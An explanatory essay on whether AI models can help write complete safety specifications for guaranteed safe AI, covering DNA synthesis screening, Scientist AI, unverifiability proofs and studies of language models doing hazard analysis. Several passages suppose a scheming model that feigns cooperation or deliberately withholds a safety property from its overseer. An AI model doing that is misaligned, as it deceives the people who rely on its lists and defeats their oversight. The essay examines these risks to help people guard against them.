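Several auditors with different backgrounds are more likely to catch omissions than one. A plumber, a chemist and an epidemiologist would each notice different gaps in the list for the water plant. This works for designs that people understand, but adding auditors may not help when a design relies on principles that the model can use but people don't understand.

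Supporters would also use narrow AI systems to look for gaps, for instance by working out surprising consequences of the current specification and showing them to people. An overseer who didn't think of a property may still see immediately that a particular permitted behaviour is absurd. If the assistant shows her that the specification lets a plant dose at full rate into standing water, she doesn't need any expertise to object.

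She does need to recognize that the consequence is bad when she sees it. That is easy when it is an overdose and hard when it is, for example, a slightly different order of messages in a handshake. The assistant must also pick out the alarming consequences from an enormous number of dull ones, and doing that well requires some knowledge of what is dangerous.

Yet the same supporters don't want to automate world modelling fully, because an AI model might make mistakes or might be scheming, meaning that it pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. They would train narrow systems to be fluent in the modelling language and have human experts use them to help write world models that people can audit.

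The same reasons apply at least as strongly to the specification, so the framework's supporters don't really defend having a strong model write the whole list and a weak overseer sign it. If AI systems wrote the formal models as well, people might have little say in what the proofs guaranteed. A narrow assistant, such as a system trained mainly on a modelling language, lowers that risk and may be easier to trust because it knows little about the world. For the same reason, it is less likely than a system with broad knowledge to suggest a property that no expert has thought of.

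In one possible compromise, a broad model proposes missing properties with reasons, the narrow assistant turns them into formal statements, and experts accept or reject each one. People keep control over which proposed properties are included, but the broad model could still deliberately withhold a property it has identified.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has supported this line of work through its Safeguarded AI programme. One part of the programme pays researchers to develop a modelling language that can express probabilities and can also leave quantities unspecified, which sound over-approximations require. The language would let experts write properties that they currently can't state precisely, and edit one another's models. It would make omissions easier to repair, but the people and AI models using it would still have to find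 them.

### Scientist AI

Bengio has proposed a different source of judgements about harm. His Scientist AI would be non-agentic, meaning that it would explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world. One version would draw hypotheses from the scientific literature, weigh them against the evidence, and reason across all of them instead of settling on the likeliest. Asked whether an action is dangerous, such a system could in principle compute:

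P(harm | action) = Σ P(hypothesis | evidence) × P(harm | action, hypothesis)

The sum runs over all the hypotheses the system considers. Suppose the action is to install the new chlorine controller. The system gives 3% weight to the hypothesis that flow sensors freeze in this plant's conditions, and estimates a 50% probability of harm if they do. That hypothesis alone adds 1.5 percentage points to the estimated probability of harm. If the overseer tolerates at most 0.1%, she rejects the controller, although neither she nor the system wrote down a property about frozen sensors.

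In such a scheme the overseer doesn't need a complete list of mechanisms, because she asks about harm directly. A minority hypothesis can be enough to stop a dangerous design. If the system really has no goals, it also has no motive to withhold a property that a favoured design violates. This would be an important benefit, because withholding would otherwise be the hardest of the three causes of omission to detect.

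A sum over hypotheses does not account for harms that none of the hypotheses describe. If none connects sensors with overdosing, that route adds nothing to the estimate of harm, which comes out reassuringly low. The system may report its uncertainty among the hypotheses it has, but this does not measure its uncertainty about the ones it lacks. One could reserve some probability for "something else", but there is no good way to decide how much harm to expect from it.

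Somebody must also define harm. A system that took "harm" to mean only illness among customers would give a truthful answer that left out harm to workers at the plant. The overseer would also have to establish that training had produced a system without goals, which she can't do just by reading its answers.

The proposal's output is also harder for people to check than a written specification. A chemist can read a list of twelve explicit properties, which may be incomplete, and object to it, but she can't do the same with an estimate of 0.04% unless the system can show which hypotheses went into it. Combining the two approaches seems better than using either alone. The Scientist AI would search for harms that a written specification permits, and people would add properties in response.

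### An attempted proof that gaps are unavoidable

All of these replies are meant to make gaps rarer. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no overseer can close them altogether. Part of the argument concerns an overseer with what Gumbau Mezquita calls a restricted observational vocabulary.

The set-up treats an AI system as a program that takes a number as input and produces an output. A program is safe only if, for every input, its output meets the condition set for that input. The overseer bases her verdict only on what the program does on a set of inputs O.

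Some safe program has an unsafe variant that the overseer can't tell apart from it. In the proof, the variant differs from the safe program only on one input w outside O, where it produces a forbidden output. The two programs behave identically on everything in O, so the overseer gives both the same verdict.

The result depends on some strong assumptions:

- The overseer judges only by observed behaviour, and can't read the program or a proof about it.
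- The set O leaves out at least one input, and nobody adjusts it to suit the program under review.
- Safety breaks down into separate conditions, one for each input.

Gumbau Mezquita's proof also needs the unstated assumption that some input outside O has a forbidden output. If safety depended only on what the program did with the input 0, an overseer who looked at 0 would miss nothing. Gumbau Mezquita therefore claims slightly too much in stating the result for every non-trivial property, meaning every property that some programs have and others lack.

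With this repair the result is correct, and a close parallel holds for lists of properties. If an overseer judges designs only by the properties on her list, she must give the same verdict to any two designs that agree on all of them, even if one of the designs poisons people. This is worth remembering, but it follows almost directly from what an omission is, and it doesn't show how often omissions occur or how serious they are.

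Gumbau Mezquita concludes more broadly that any verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour and will therefore have blind spots of this kind. This is true of testing but not of proofs, because a finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs. For example, a proof can show that a sorting program puts every list in order.

The preprint also relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Guaranteed safe AI doesn't require such an algorithm, because its gatekeeper can reject any design without a valid proof, including many safe ones. The preprint allows for this arrangement, which it calls proof-carrying code, and correctly notes that the system can't carry out a safe action if the proof is too long for the verifier.

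Another theorem bears on having one AI system check another's list. Gumbau Mezquita considers a tower of AI supervisors, each checking the one below. The theorem assumes that every supervisor is Turing-complete (able in principle to carry out any computation) and rewrites itself, and that its rewriting can turn a safe program into an unsafe one. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can always determine in advance whether a supervisor will still be reliable after its next rewrite, and any supervisor added on top has the same problem.

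That is a reason not to let a self-modifying system approve specifications indefinitely based on one early check. It has little bearing on cases where developers fix a model's weights and ask it once for a list of properties. The theorem also doesn't cover a proof checker of a few hundred lines that never rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that no general theorem can settle whether a particular system will ever fall into one of these gaps, and treats that as an empirical question.

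## The DNA synthesis machine: choosing one property to stand for safety

A DNA synthesis machine turns a sequence in a computer file into a physical molecule. Laboratories order synthetic DNA from companies that run such machines, or make it themselves on a benchtop model. Most of it goes into ordinary research, but somebody could also use it to make parts of a dangerous virus. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have therefore proposed a machine that makes DNA only when given a proof. They have given several answers about what the proof should establish.

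### From "safe for humans" to a whitelist

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, imagine a terrorist group that uses advanced AI to design a virus and hires a laboratory to make it. The paper calls for a provable check at every stage. AI systems for biochemical design would not produce anything "unless they were provably safe for humans", and "DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety". The phrase "safe for humans" applies to the design systems, and the sentence does not define "safety" for the synthesis machine.

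Critics interpreted both in the broad sense. Hatfield-Dodds took the proposal to mean that the machine must formally verify that the DNA is safe for humans, and said this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and he thinks such a proof would also need quantum chemistry.

Another critic, Andrew Dickson, argues that nobody can predict a virus's virulence without simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI framework, addresses his objection. If Dickson is right, the proof is a very long way off. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

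Omohundro replied in a comment under Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had assumed a whitelist of permitted sequences, drawn up by something like a biosafety board, and had never wanted the machine to work out which sequences are safe. It would only have to refuse any sequence not on the list. The whitelist isn't mentioned in the 2023 sentence, but it does answer the critics, because comparing a sequence with a list takes no biology, and proving that a machine always makes the comparison is an ordinary engineering problem.

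A whitelist also guards against dangers that nobody on the board has foreseen, because it forbids every new sequence until the board approves it. But this blocks harmless new sequences too. There are 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰², possible sequences of 1,000 letters, and researchers often want one that nobody has made before. The board would have to decide whether each new sequence they request is safe, which is the question the critics called unanswerable, though it could decide on ordinary evidence, without a proof.

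### A property that stops at the cell membrane

Ammann's own answer is a narrower property that a machine could check for new sequences. She grants that predicting how often a particular person would cough after catching a virus would take an impossible amount of measurement and computing. A guarantee that the virus can't infect people at all needs much less, because a virus has to get into a human cell to infect anyone. So she proposes to examine that step alone:

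1. List every protein that the virus codes for, and every protein on the outer membrane of human cells.
2. For each pair, model a tiny patch of membrane and determine whether the viral protein could help the virus get in.
3. If no pair allows entry, conclude that the virus can't infect a human.

In place of "this sequence is safe for humans", the machine would prove:

*No protein that this sequence codes for lets a virus enter a human cell.*

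The substitution works because entry is a necessary step:

infection ⇒ entry, so no entry ⇒ no infection

This makes the proof easier in two ways. It can stop at the membrane, so nobody has to model the immune system, the organs or the course of an illness. It also breaks into small problems that a computer can check separately. If a virus codes for 10 proteins and human cells carry 5,000 kinds on their surface (both numbers are illustrative), there are 50,000 pairs to check.

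The check can also err towards refusal. When the modeller can't establish whether a pair allows entry, the machine can assume that it does and refuse the sequence. Supporters recommend the same approach, called sound over-approximation, for physical plants. Ammann accepts that her property would rule out some helpful gene therapies.

With so many pairs, though, even rare failures by the prover can block most harmless sequences. Suppose that for a harmless sequence the prover fails to rule out entry for one pair in 10,000. If these failures are independent, the chance that all 50,000 pairs pass is 0.9999 to the power 50,000, or about 0.7%. The machine would refuse more than 99% of harmless sequences of that size. To let 90% of them through, the prover could fail on no more than about one pair in 475,000.

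Hatfield-Dodds seems to have been thinking of this kind of problem when he replied, in the same comment thread, that it is "risible" to claim that "non-vacuous" over-approximations are feasible. A vacuous over-approximation is perfectly safe but rules out nearly everything. Neither side has shown how many useful sequences would pass Ammann's check, and a demonstration on even a small set of proteins would be more informative than further argument. Hatfield-Dodds's point about quantum chemistry is also still partly right, since proving that two proteins can't interact in a certain way is much harder than predicting that they probably don't.

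Ammann agrees that the strict property blocks too much, and she suggests relaxing it. Scientists would look for an antibody against each protein that might help a virus get into cells, and the machine would refuse only the sequences for which no antibody can be found. Hospitals could make the antibodies, and a network would monitor the environment for the proteins. She says this is too hard for present capabilities and offers it partly as an illustration.

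The strict rule never lets a dangerous virus leave the machine, but the relaxed rule might, and safety then depends on whether the monitoring detects it and the antibodies arrive in time. A proof about the relaxed rule would need a world model that includes hospitals and supply chains, which brings back much of the complexity removed by stopping the model at the membrane.

### Harms that take another route

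Here the sets D, S and A contain sequences instead of behaviours. D is the set of sequences the machine will make, S is the set the property allows, and A is the set that is acceptable to make.

Ammann's strict property fails in both directions. It rejects some gene therapies that it should accept (they lie in A but outside S), which makes it unsound in Lahiri's sense. Ammann admits this failure, which costs money and perhaps slows medical progress but doesn't make the machine dangerous.

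The other failure is that the property omits some harms. DNA can also lead to harm through poisons, diseases caused by microbes other than viruses, and damage to crops or livestock. Some of these harms don't involve a virus entering a human cell, so the property allows them. S therefore contains sequences outside A, and a machine could make one of them even with a flawless proof. Ammann writes that screening for proteins that bind to human cells would capture "all dangerous sequences", but her argument supports this only for viruses that infect people.

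Making a specification stricter about viruses doesn't make it cover the harms it omits. The modeller could make the membrane check ten times more cautious, which would greatly hinder gene therapy, and a wheat disease would still pass. An overseer who is told that a specification is "conservative" should therefore ask which harms it is conservative about.

Ammann chose this property as an example in an online argument, so it would be unfair to treat it as her finished specification. The omission is also easy to see, because an overseer with no training in biology knows that poisons exist and could ask about them after reading the one sentence. A lay reader can spot a gap even in the original phrase, since a crop disease might be safe for humans in the narrow sense and still cause a famine.

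It helps to state the broad goal beside the narrow property, along with the argument that connects them. For Ammann's property, that argument is "no entry, therefore no infection". An overseer who asked for safety can then see that "no infection" covers less than she wanted. She can't make that comparison if she receives only the narrow property and its proof.

### Provable or right

The critics and Ammann are partly answering different questions. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds ask whether anyone can prove that a sequence is safe for humans, and they are very likely correct that nobody currently can. Ammann proposes a property that people might be able to prove. That is a good reply to the claim that nothing useful about DNA can be proved, but it leaves open whether the provable property is the right one.

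The two questions favor different properties because, as with the water plant, a broader property needs a world model that describes more and is harder to prove. After a few rounds of criticism about feasibility, the people writing a specification may settle for the best property they can prove and still call it safety.

Hatfield-Dodds would prefer that researchers spend their time on threat modelling instead of proofs about a world model. Threat modelling means asking directly what could go wrong and why. It also produces a list that people can leave things off just as easily, but nobody will mistake that list for a guarantee.

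### What a capable model could add

The natural fix is to give each route to harm its own conservative property. For each class of harm, someone identifies a step necessary for that harm, such as entry for infection, and requires a proof that the sequence doesn't enable that step.

A model that knows more biology than its overseer could be very good at this. It might identify classes of harm that few specialists have considered, find a necessary step that is easy to check, or show that one property already covers two classes. Tegmark and Omohundro want specification to stay in human hands, "but assisted by AGI to ensure that all desirable properties are fully specified" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability in every area). People would write the properties and the AI would make sure that none is missing, which is the part of the work people are least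 able to check.

Suppose the model hands an overseer without biological training eight properties, each with a proof and a short explanation. She can do quite a lot with any one of them:

- run the proof checker
- ask several biologists whether the harm really needs the step that the property blocks
- test whether the property rejects sequences that experts already consider dangerous and accepts ones they consider harmless

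She still can't tell whether there is a ninth class of harm. In a mathematical proof by cases, the definitions usually guarantee that the cases are exhaustive, as they do when we divide integers into even and odd. But nobody has a definition of biological harm from which all the ways of causing it follow. Biologists learned the known ways by observation, so no proof checker can confirm that these eight classes are the only ones.

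Showing the list to many independent experts is harder here than for a water plant, because a detailed list of ways to cause harm could help someone who wanted to cause it. Its owners would have good reason to share it with only a few people. A model might also omit a property because its developers trained it to refuse questions about dangerous biology, rather than out of ignorance or bad faith. An overseer might deal with this simply by giving a trusted reviewer access to a version that will answer.

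The model could instead propose sequences for a whitelist one at a time. Anything that it and the board failed to consider would stay forbidden, so the model's blind spots would do less damage. But the board would have to accept slow progress.

### Who defines a sequence of concern

Companies that sell synthetic DNA already screen orders, and US officials have had to define the "sequences of concern" they should look for. According to *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, guidance from 2010 recommended looking for sequences unique to pathogens and toxins that the government already regulated. In 2023, revised guidance extended the term to all sequences that contribute to pathogenicity or toxicity, whether or not they come from a regulated agent. This definition is broader than Ammann's property because it includes toxins.

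It is also harder to apply. Gammack, who works at a synthesis company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that most current systems compare orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins. These systems therefore test whether an order resembles a database entry. Many companies voluntarily follow a common protocol written by an industry consortium.

A 2024 White House framework was supposed to move screening from resemblance to function on 13 October 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, noted that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this. EBRC (2025), an engineering-biology consortium, had already told the White House that officials can judge suppliers only on screening elements that are clearly defined, measurable, and that someone has developed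 a way to assess. This is a fair demand from people who face penalties, but it favours resemblance, which is easier to measure than what an unfamiliar sequence would do.

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework with a new policy, NSTM-6. Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describe it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). The policy makes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, responsible for maintaining both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for determining them. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy from certified suppliers, which must use a screener that NIST has verified. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't bind privately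 funded buyers, and NIST's duties depend on available funding.

Benchtop machines must refuse any job without authorisation from a verified screener, meaning one that has passed NIST's tests. The exception is limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This is close to the machine Tegmark and Omohundro described, except that permission comes from a screener instead of a proof. NIST will also stage attacks on screeners and suppliers to look for weaknesses, and NTI wants Congress to authorise tests against AI-designed sequences too.

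The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on the same problem, and Hopkins (2026) compares their efforts in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Hopkins expects that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to sell to American customers, so a NIST definition could have influence well beyond the laboratories it formally covers.

An algorithm that determines which sequences are of concern is part of the specification, and a model could supply that algorithm. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, officials planning the expanded definition under the 2024 framework named predictive modelling of "novel or unknown sequences" among the advances that would inform it. If NIST adopts such a model, its staff won't be able to read the definition as they would a list. They can test the model on sequences whose effects biologists know, but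 it would mainly be used to judge sequences whose effects are unknown.

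## Language models doing hazard analysis

In a hazard analysis, a team systematically lists the ways a design could hurt people or do other serious damage, usually before anyone builds it, and writes a requirement to prevent each one. Each requirement is a property, so experiments with model-written hazard analyses are the most direct evidence on whether a model can choose the properties for a physical design.

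Researchers have tried language models on at least three hazard analysis procedures. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a chemical plant's piping diagram and asks at each point what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped or the pressure rose. Carmakers use hazard analysis and risk assessment, which comes from the safety standard ISO 26262. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

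### The four steps of STPA

STPA starts from the observation that accidents can happen although no component has failed, because components that each work as designed interact badly. KRACK fits this description, since a laptop that followed the Wi-Fi standard was still open to attack. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, summarise the method in four steps:

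1. Define the losses and hazards. A loss is harm to something people value, such as a death or a polluted river. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and machines control which others, with the commands they send and the feedback they receive.
3. Go through every command and look for unsafe control actions, meaning circumstances in which the command, or its absence, leads to a hazard.
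4. Find loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about, or how the system could reach a hazard even though the controller gave the right command.

In step 3 the analyst considers whether it could be unsafe to (1) withhold each command, (2) give it, (3) give it too early, too late or out of order, or (4) stop it too soon or continue it too long.

Hazard analysis can take a lot of work even for a small system. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a system with only 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. But the analysis can be worth the effort. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects that would probably have allowed Google to prevent at least four major incidents if someone had found them at the start.

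### One command, four cells

As an illustration, take an insulin pump with a controller that reads a glucose sensor and can send the motor one command, "deliver insulin". The loss is injury or death of the patient, and the hazard is that the patient has too much or too little insulin in the body. Step 3 then gives a grid with four cells, and each entry leads to a property:

| How the command can be unsafe | Unsafe control action | Property |
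|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller orders no insulin while blood sugar stays high | The controller always orders insulin when blood sugar stays above the upper limit |
| Given when harmful | The controller orders insulin while blood sugar is already low | The controller never orders insulin when blood sugar is below the lower limit |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller orders the dose for a meal long before the patient eats | The controller never orders a mealtime dose before the patient confirms the meal |
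| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller keeps the motor running after the full dose has gone in | The controller always stops the motor once the full dose has gone in |

Step 4 is to work out how each of these could happen. The controller might order insulin for a patient with low blood sugar because the sensor reads too high. Or it might order the right dose, but the patient might get none because the tube is blocked.

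An overseer with no medical training can at least check that all four cells have an entry and that every entry has a property to prevent it. If the model had skipped the question about timing, she would see a blank. A plain list of properties, like "authentication, secrecy" for WPA2, would not show her that a question had been skipped.

A cell that has an entry can still be incomplete. The last cell in the table covers delivery that goes on too long but omits delivery that stops halfway through a dose. She can catch this omission by comparing the entry with its heading, but she would need to know more about diabetes to see that a cell lacks a second circumstance in which insulin is harmful.

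The grid also covers only the commands shown in the control structure diagram. Suppose the pump comes with a phone app that lets the patient order an extra dose, and the model leaves the app out of the diagram. The app's command needs four cells, including one for an extra dose ordered just after the pump has delivered one. The overseer can check every cell in the grid without learning that these four are missing, because the grid has no blanks where they should be.

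She still has a better chance of finding a missing command than a missing property, because many commands leave traces in the design. An engineer can search the pump's software for every message the motor accepts and compare the result with the diagram. The search won't find injections that a relative gives the patient by hand, or show whether the list of losses is too short.

The researchers who analysed WPA2 left key installation out of their model of the protocol, and they would probably have left it out of a control structure too. If they had treated "install the key" as a command, a grid might have helped them, because asking what happens when a device gives that command at the wrong moment leads fairly directly to asking what happens when it installs a key twice.

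### Letting software draw the grid

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built the grid into a tool. A language model writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure freely. An ordinary program then creates one slot for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe control action, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. Tetteh and colleagues call the result "completeness by construction". This means only that no slot is empty, which is weaker than ruling out every unacceptable behaviour.

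Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool with five models on an automatic emergency brake, an infusion pump and a landing controller for drones. Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system, and GPT-4o produced 45. The program creates four slots for every command but lets the model decide how many commands to put in the diagram and which slots are inapplicable, so the gap must come from those decisions. They did not compare these analyses with an expert's, so the longest may contain padding and the shortest may be adequate. But an overseer who saw only GPT-4o's completed grid could not tell that another model had listed about four times as many unsafe control actions.

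A slot can also have an entry that nobody thought about. When DeepSeek-V3 returned truncated answers for eight slots, the tool recorded those slots as not applicable. The tool logs such cases, so an overseer can find them if she reads the log as well as the grid.

Models seem to do well at the part of the work that the grid makes checkable. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they were effective at working through a similar checklist, of six ways a command can go wrong, for software with machine-learning components. They did worse without such support. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA on their own and found that both failed to follow up on their earlier outputs, which is a serious fault because each step of STPA depends on the one before.

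Some developers therefore put a human check before the grid. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a tool that first turns a short account of the system into a fuller description and a set of requirements. An engineer reviews these before the model proposes any hazards. She can add a missing phone app then, while the list is short and describes the system rather than its possible failures.

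Hazard analysis by language models depends on having a stable system to describe. *ARGOS* (2026) objects that existing tools start from a fixed list of robot functions, such as navigating and lifting. No such list exists for a robot that follows whatever instructions its user gives it.

### Completeness criteria from 1991

Engineers were trying to make completeness checkable long before language models. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues (1991), in *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems*, defined criteria for finding errors in the requirements of software that controls physical equipment. They treat the software as a state machine, which is always in one of a set of states and moves between them in response to inputs. University of Washington's *Whence formulae?*, a set of course slides, gives four of the criteria in plain words:

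- The software should use all the information that its sensors provide.
- The requirements should cover behaviour before start-up, after shutdown and while the software is off-line.
- Every state needs a defined response to every possible input, including the case where an expected input doesn't arrive in time.
- The conditions for different responses must leave no doubt about which one applies.

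The last two have a simple logical form. Let c₁, c₂, …, cₖ be the conditions under which the software leaves a given state or deliberately stays in it. Then at least one condition must hold whatever happens, and no two may hold together:

c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₖ is always true

cᵢ ∧ cⱼ is never true when i ≠ j

Suppose the insulin pump is required to deliver insulin when the sensor reads above 180 and to stop when it reads below 70. These requirements don't specify what the pump should do when the reading is between 70 and 180, or when the sensor stops sending readings. A program can find both gaps without any medical knowledge, so a weak overseer can fully rely on this check.

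The criteria would miss the frozen flow sensor in the water plant, because a frozen sensor keeps sending a normal reading and the requirements already define a response to that reading. The criteria also can't show that a response is a good one. The rule "deliver the maximum dose whenever the sensor goes silent" would supply a missing response but could kill the patient. Jaffe and colleagues consider only the described behaviour of the computer, so their checks don't cover a danger that reaches the computer through none of its inputs, such as the relative's injection.

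### What current models leave out

In *SAFARI*, published in September 2026, Wu, Wang and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 3,000 cases from industrial car projects. Certified safety engineers had written the original analyses in workshops. All the cases concern one malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, in different combinations of road, weather, traffic, speed and distance. The models had to describe the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk, and then rate the danger.

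Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, scored the descriptions by comparing them with the engineers'. Its scores correlated strongly with certified engineers' scores on a sample of 180 outputs. Every case states the malfunction and the scenario, so the test is easier than listing hazards from scratch.

With a few worked examples in the prompt, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. No model scored above 0.200 for the causal chain that leads to the accident and its link to the scenario. Wu and colleagues conclude that models are much better at describing hazards than at rating them, but much of that difference comes from the near-perfect scores for naming the people at risk.

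The models usually identified the malfunction but left out the circumstances that made it dangerous, such as a bend, a slippery surface, poor visibility or surrounding traffic. In one case, the engineers described a car that speeds up on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead. The scenario gave the distance, so omitting it was an error. But the scenario as printed doesn't mention a slope, so part of the low score may reflect information that the engineers had and the model lacked.

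A similar weakness appears in *HARNESS* (2025), which describes a system that writes hazard reports for work at US Department of Energy sites. GPT-4 rated 20 of its reports at 5.0 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.0 for completeness. The reports covered the major hazards but missed some specific to the facility. GPT-4 compared each report with the work plan rather than an expert's list, so omitting a hazard that neither the plan nor GPT-4 suggested could not lower the score.

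If models mostly miss what is particular to a place, an overseer may be able to help even when she knows much less engineering than the model. The operator of the water plant might not know how flow sensors work, but she knows that the pump house has no heating, a fact the model can use only if somebody tells it.

### Hazards that the model finds and then dismisses

A hazard can appear in the analysis and still not lead to a property. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. They then use a fixed table to convert the three ratings into a level from A to D, where D requires the strictest safeguards. The level below A is "QM", for quality management, which means the hazard needs no special safety requirement.

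Wu and colleagues found that the models they tested were poor at this. They scored the answers with macro-F1, which is 1 for perfect answers and gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. The best model scored 0.261. A few hand-written rules based on facts such as the difference in speed scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

Asking the models to reason step by step made the most dangerous error more common. With only worked examples, the models wrongly dismissed as QM 14.9% of the cases that engineers had placed at levels A to C. When they also reasoned step by step, they dismissed 41.0%. For level C, the highest in the data, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

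This is an omission in which the lister identifies a problem but judges it irrelevant. An overseer who sees the ratings can ask why a car that lurches towards a pedestrian was rated harmless, but not if she receives only the final list of safety requirements, which leaves out the dismissed hazards.

### How much of the list is good, and how much of it is there

Most experiments measure the share of a model's items that are correct or useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the losses, hazards and control structure that people had prepared for an aircraft's wheel brakes, and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions. Annotators familiar with STPA judged 39 correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect.

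A 78% success rate is respectable, but it doesn't account for hazards the model missed. A model could score 100% by listing only the ten most obvious hazards. An overseer needs to know the model's recall, the share of real hazards it finds, which researchers usually estimate by comparing its list with an expert's.

*Improving System Safety in Aviation* reports a test of a small Llama model with extra training in extracting losses and hazards from documents that describe planned aviation systems. Of the items the model proposed, 80% were right, and it found 81% of the reference items. At that rate, it would find every item in a list of 20 independent items less than 2% of the time. Only 35 of the 134 documents were authentic and an AI model wrote the other 99, so the test is weak evidence about real projects.

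Fraunhofer IKS tested its own tool on a manufacturing task that people and robots share, comparing it with a plain language model and with expert workshops. The tool did better than the plain model and saved the experts effort, but it "still falls short of expert-only completeness". The institute doesn't say how far short, and it tested only a limited case.

A model's worksheet can also resemble an expert's, apparently by using the right terms in the right places, even when most of its scenarios are wrong. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping diagram and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios described something that could happen in the plant. Gemini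 wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which between 7 and 13 would have been valid.

Tests that supply the candidate answers are an even weaker guide, because a model that recognises a hazard among the options might not have listed it on its own. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* combines 765 multiple-choice questions with 404 realistic laboratory scenarios, and concludes that current models are far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work.

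### Results from 2023 and 2024

The first experiments used much weaker models. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) had an analyst discuss three increasingly complex versions of a simple system with ChatGPT, and concluded that such models may be useful to analysts. Siddique (2026) reports in *The Competence Shadow* that 64% of the responses in that study contained useful information, while Raeisdanaei and colleagues say that less than half were correct. Both could be true, since a partly wrong answer can still contain useful information.

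Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, applied ChatGPT to emergency braking and managing electricity demand. They found it unreliable without human help, but thought that with a carefully designed process it might outperform experts. In 2024 Nouri and colleagues used language models to write safety requirements for autonomous driving. Wu and colleagues count this among studies that showed how models could save effort and support expert review, but that did not measure performance on a large scale.

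In some early failures, the model gave answers of the wrong form. MIT's *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of workshop slides, describes an attempt to have ChatGPT identify hazards for a communications satellite. ChatGPT kept listing component failures, such as a processing unit that doesn't execute commands. The STPA Handbook defines a hazard as a state of the whole system, and none of ChatGPT's hazards fitted that definition.

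Form is now much less of a problem, partly because tools such as the one by Tetteh and colleagues impose it. The share of usable items also seems to have risen. Siddique reports that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that GPT-4 wrote in a 2024 study. In the wheel-brake test a year later, annotators found 22% incorrect or useless. The comparison is rough, because the systems and the judges differed and GPT-4o also received a diagram of the whole control structure. These results do not show a similar improvement in recall, which the early studies did not establish either.

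### An expert's list is not the truth

Suppose a design has 40 real hazards and experts list 30 of them. A model that finds 27 of the 30 has a recall of 90% against their list, whether it also finds all ten of the hazards the experts missed or none of them. Finding those ten would lower its precision from 100% to 73%, because the scoring would treat them as errors and only 27 of its 37 items would match the list.

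So a model that is better than the experts can look worse than one that copies them. Siddique adds that expert lists also vary, and that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident) for the same system.

An extra item may be noise or something the experts missed. Researchers have told the two apart in a few ways, the simplest being to read the extra items. Raeisdanaei and colleagues did this in a second experiment, in which GPT-4o had to identify which hazards lead to which losses in five example systems from the STPA Handbook. Across 75 possible pairs, it found every link that the Handbook lists. For a radiation therapy machine, half of the links it proposed were not in the Handbook.

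Some of the extra links turned out to be right. The Handbook lists unnecessary radiation to a non-patient as a hazard and physical injury to a patient or non-patient as a loss, but doesn't link the two. The experts who invented the method chose the Handbook's links, and the omission was found when a model proposed the missing one. An attentive reader could have noticed it because both statements were on the list, but a hazard missing from the list altogether would have been much harder to spot. The researchers judged the extra links produced by their own tool, so they had some reason to be generous.

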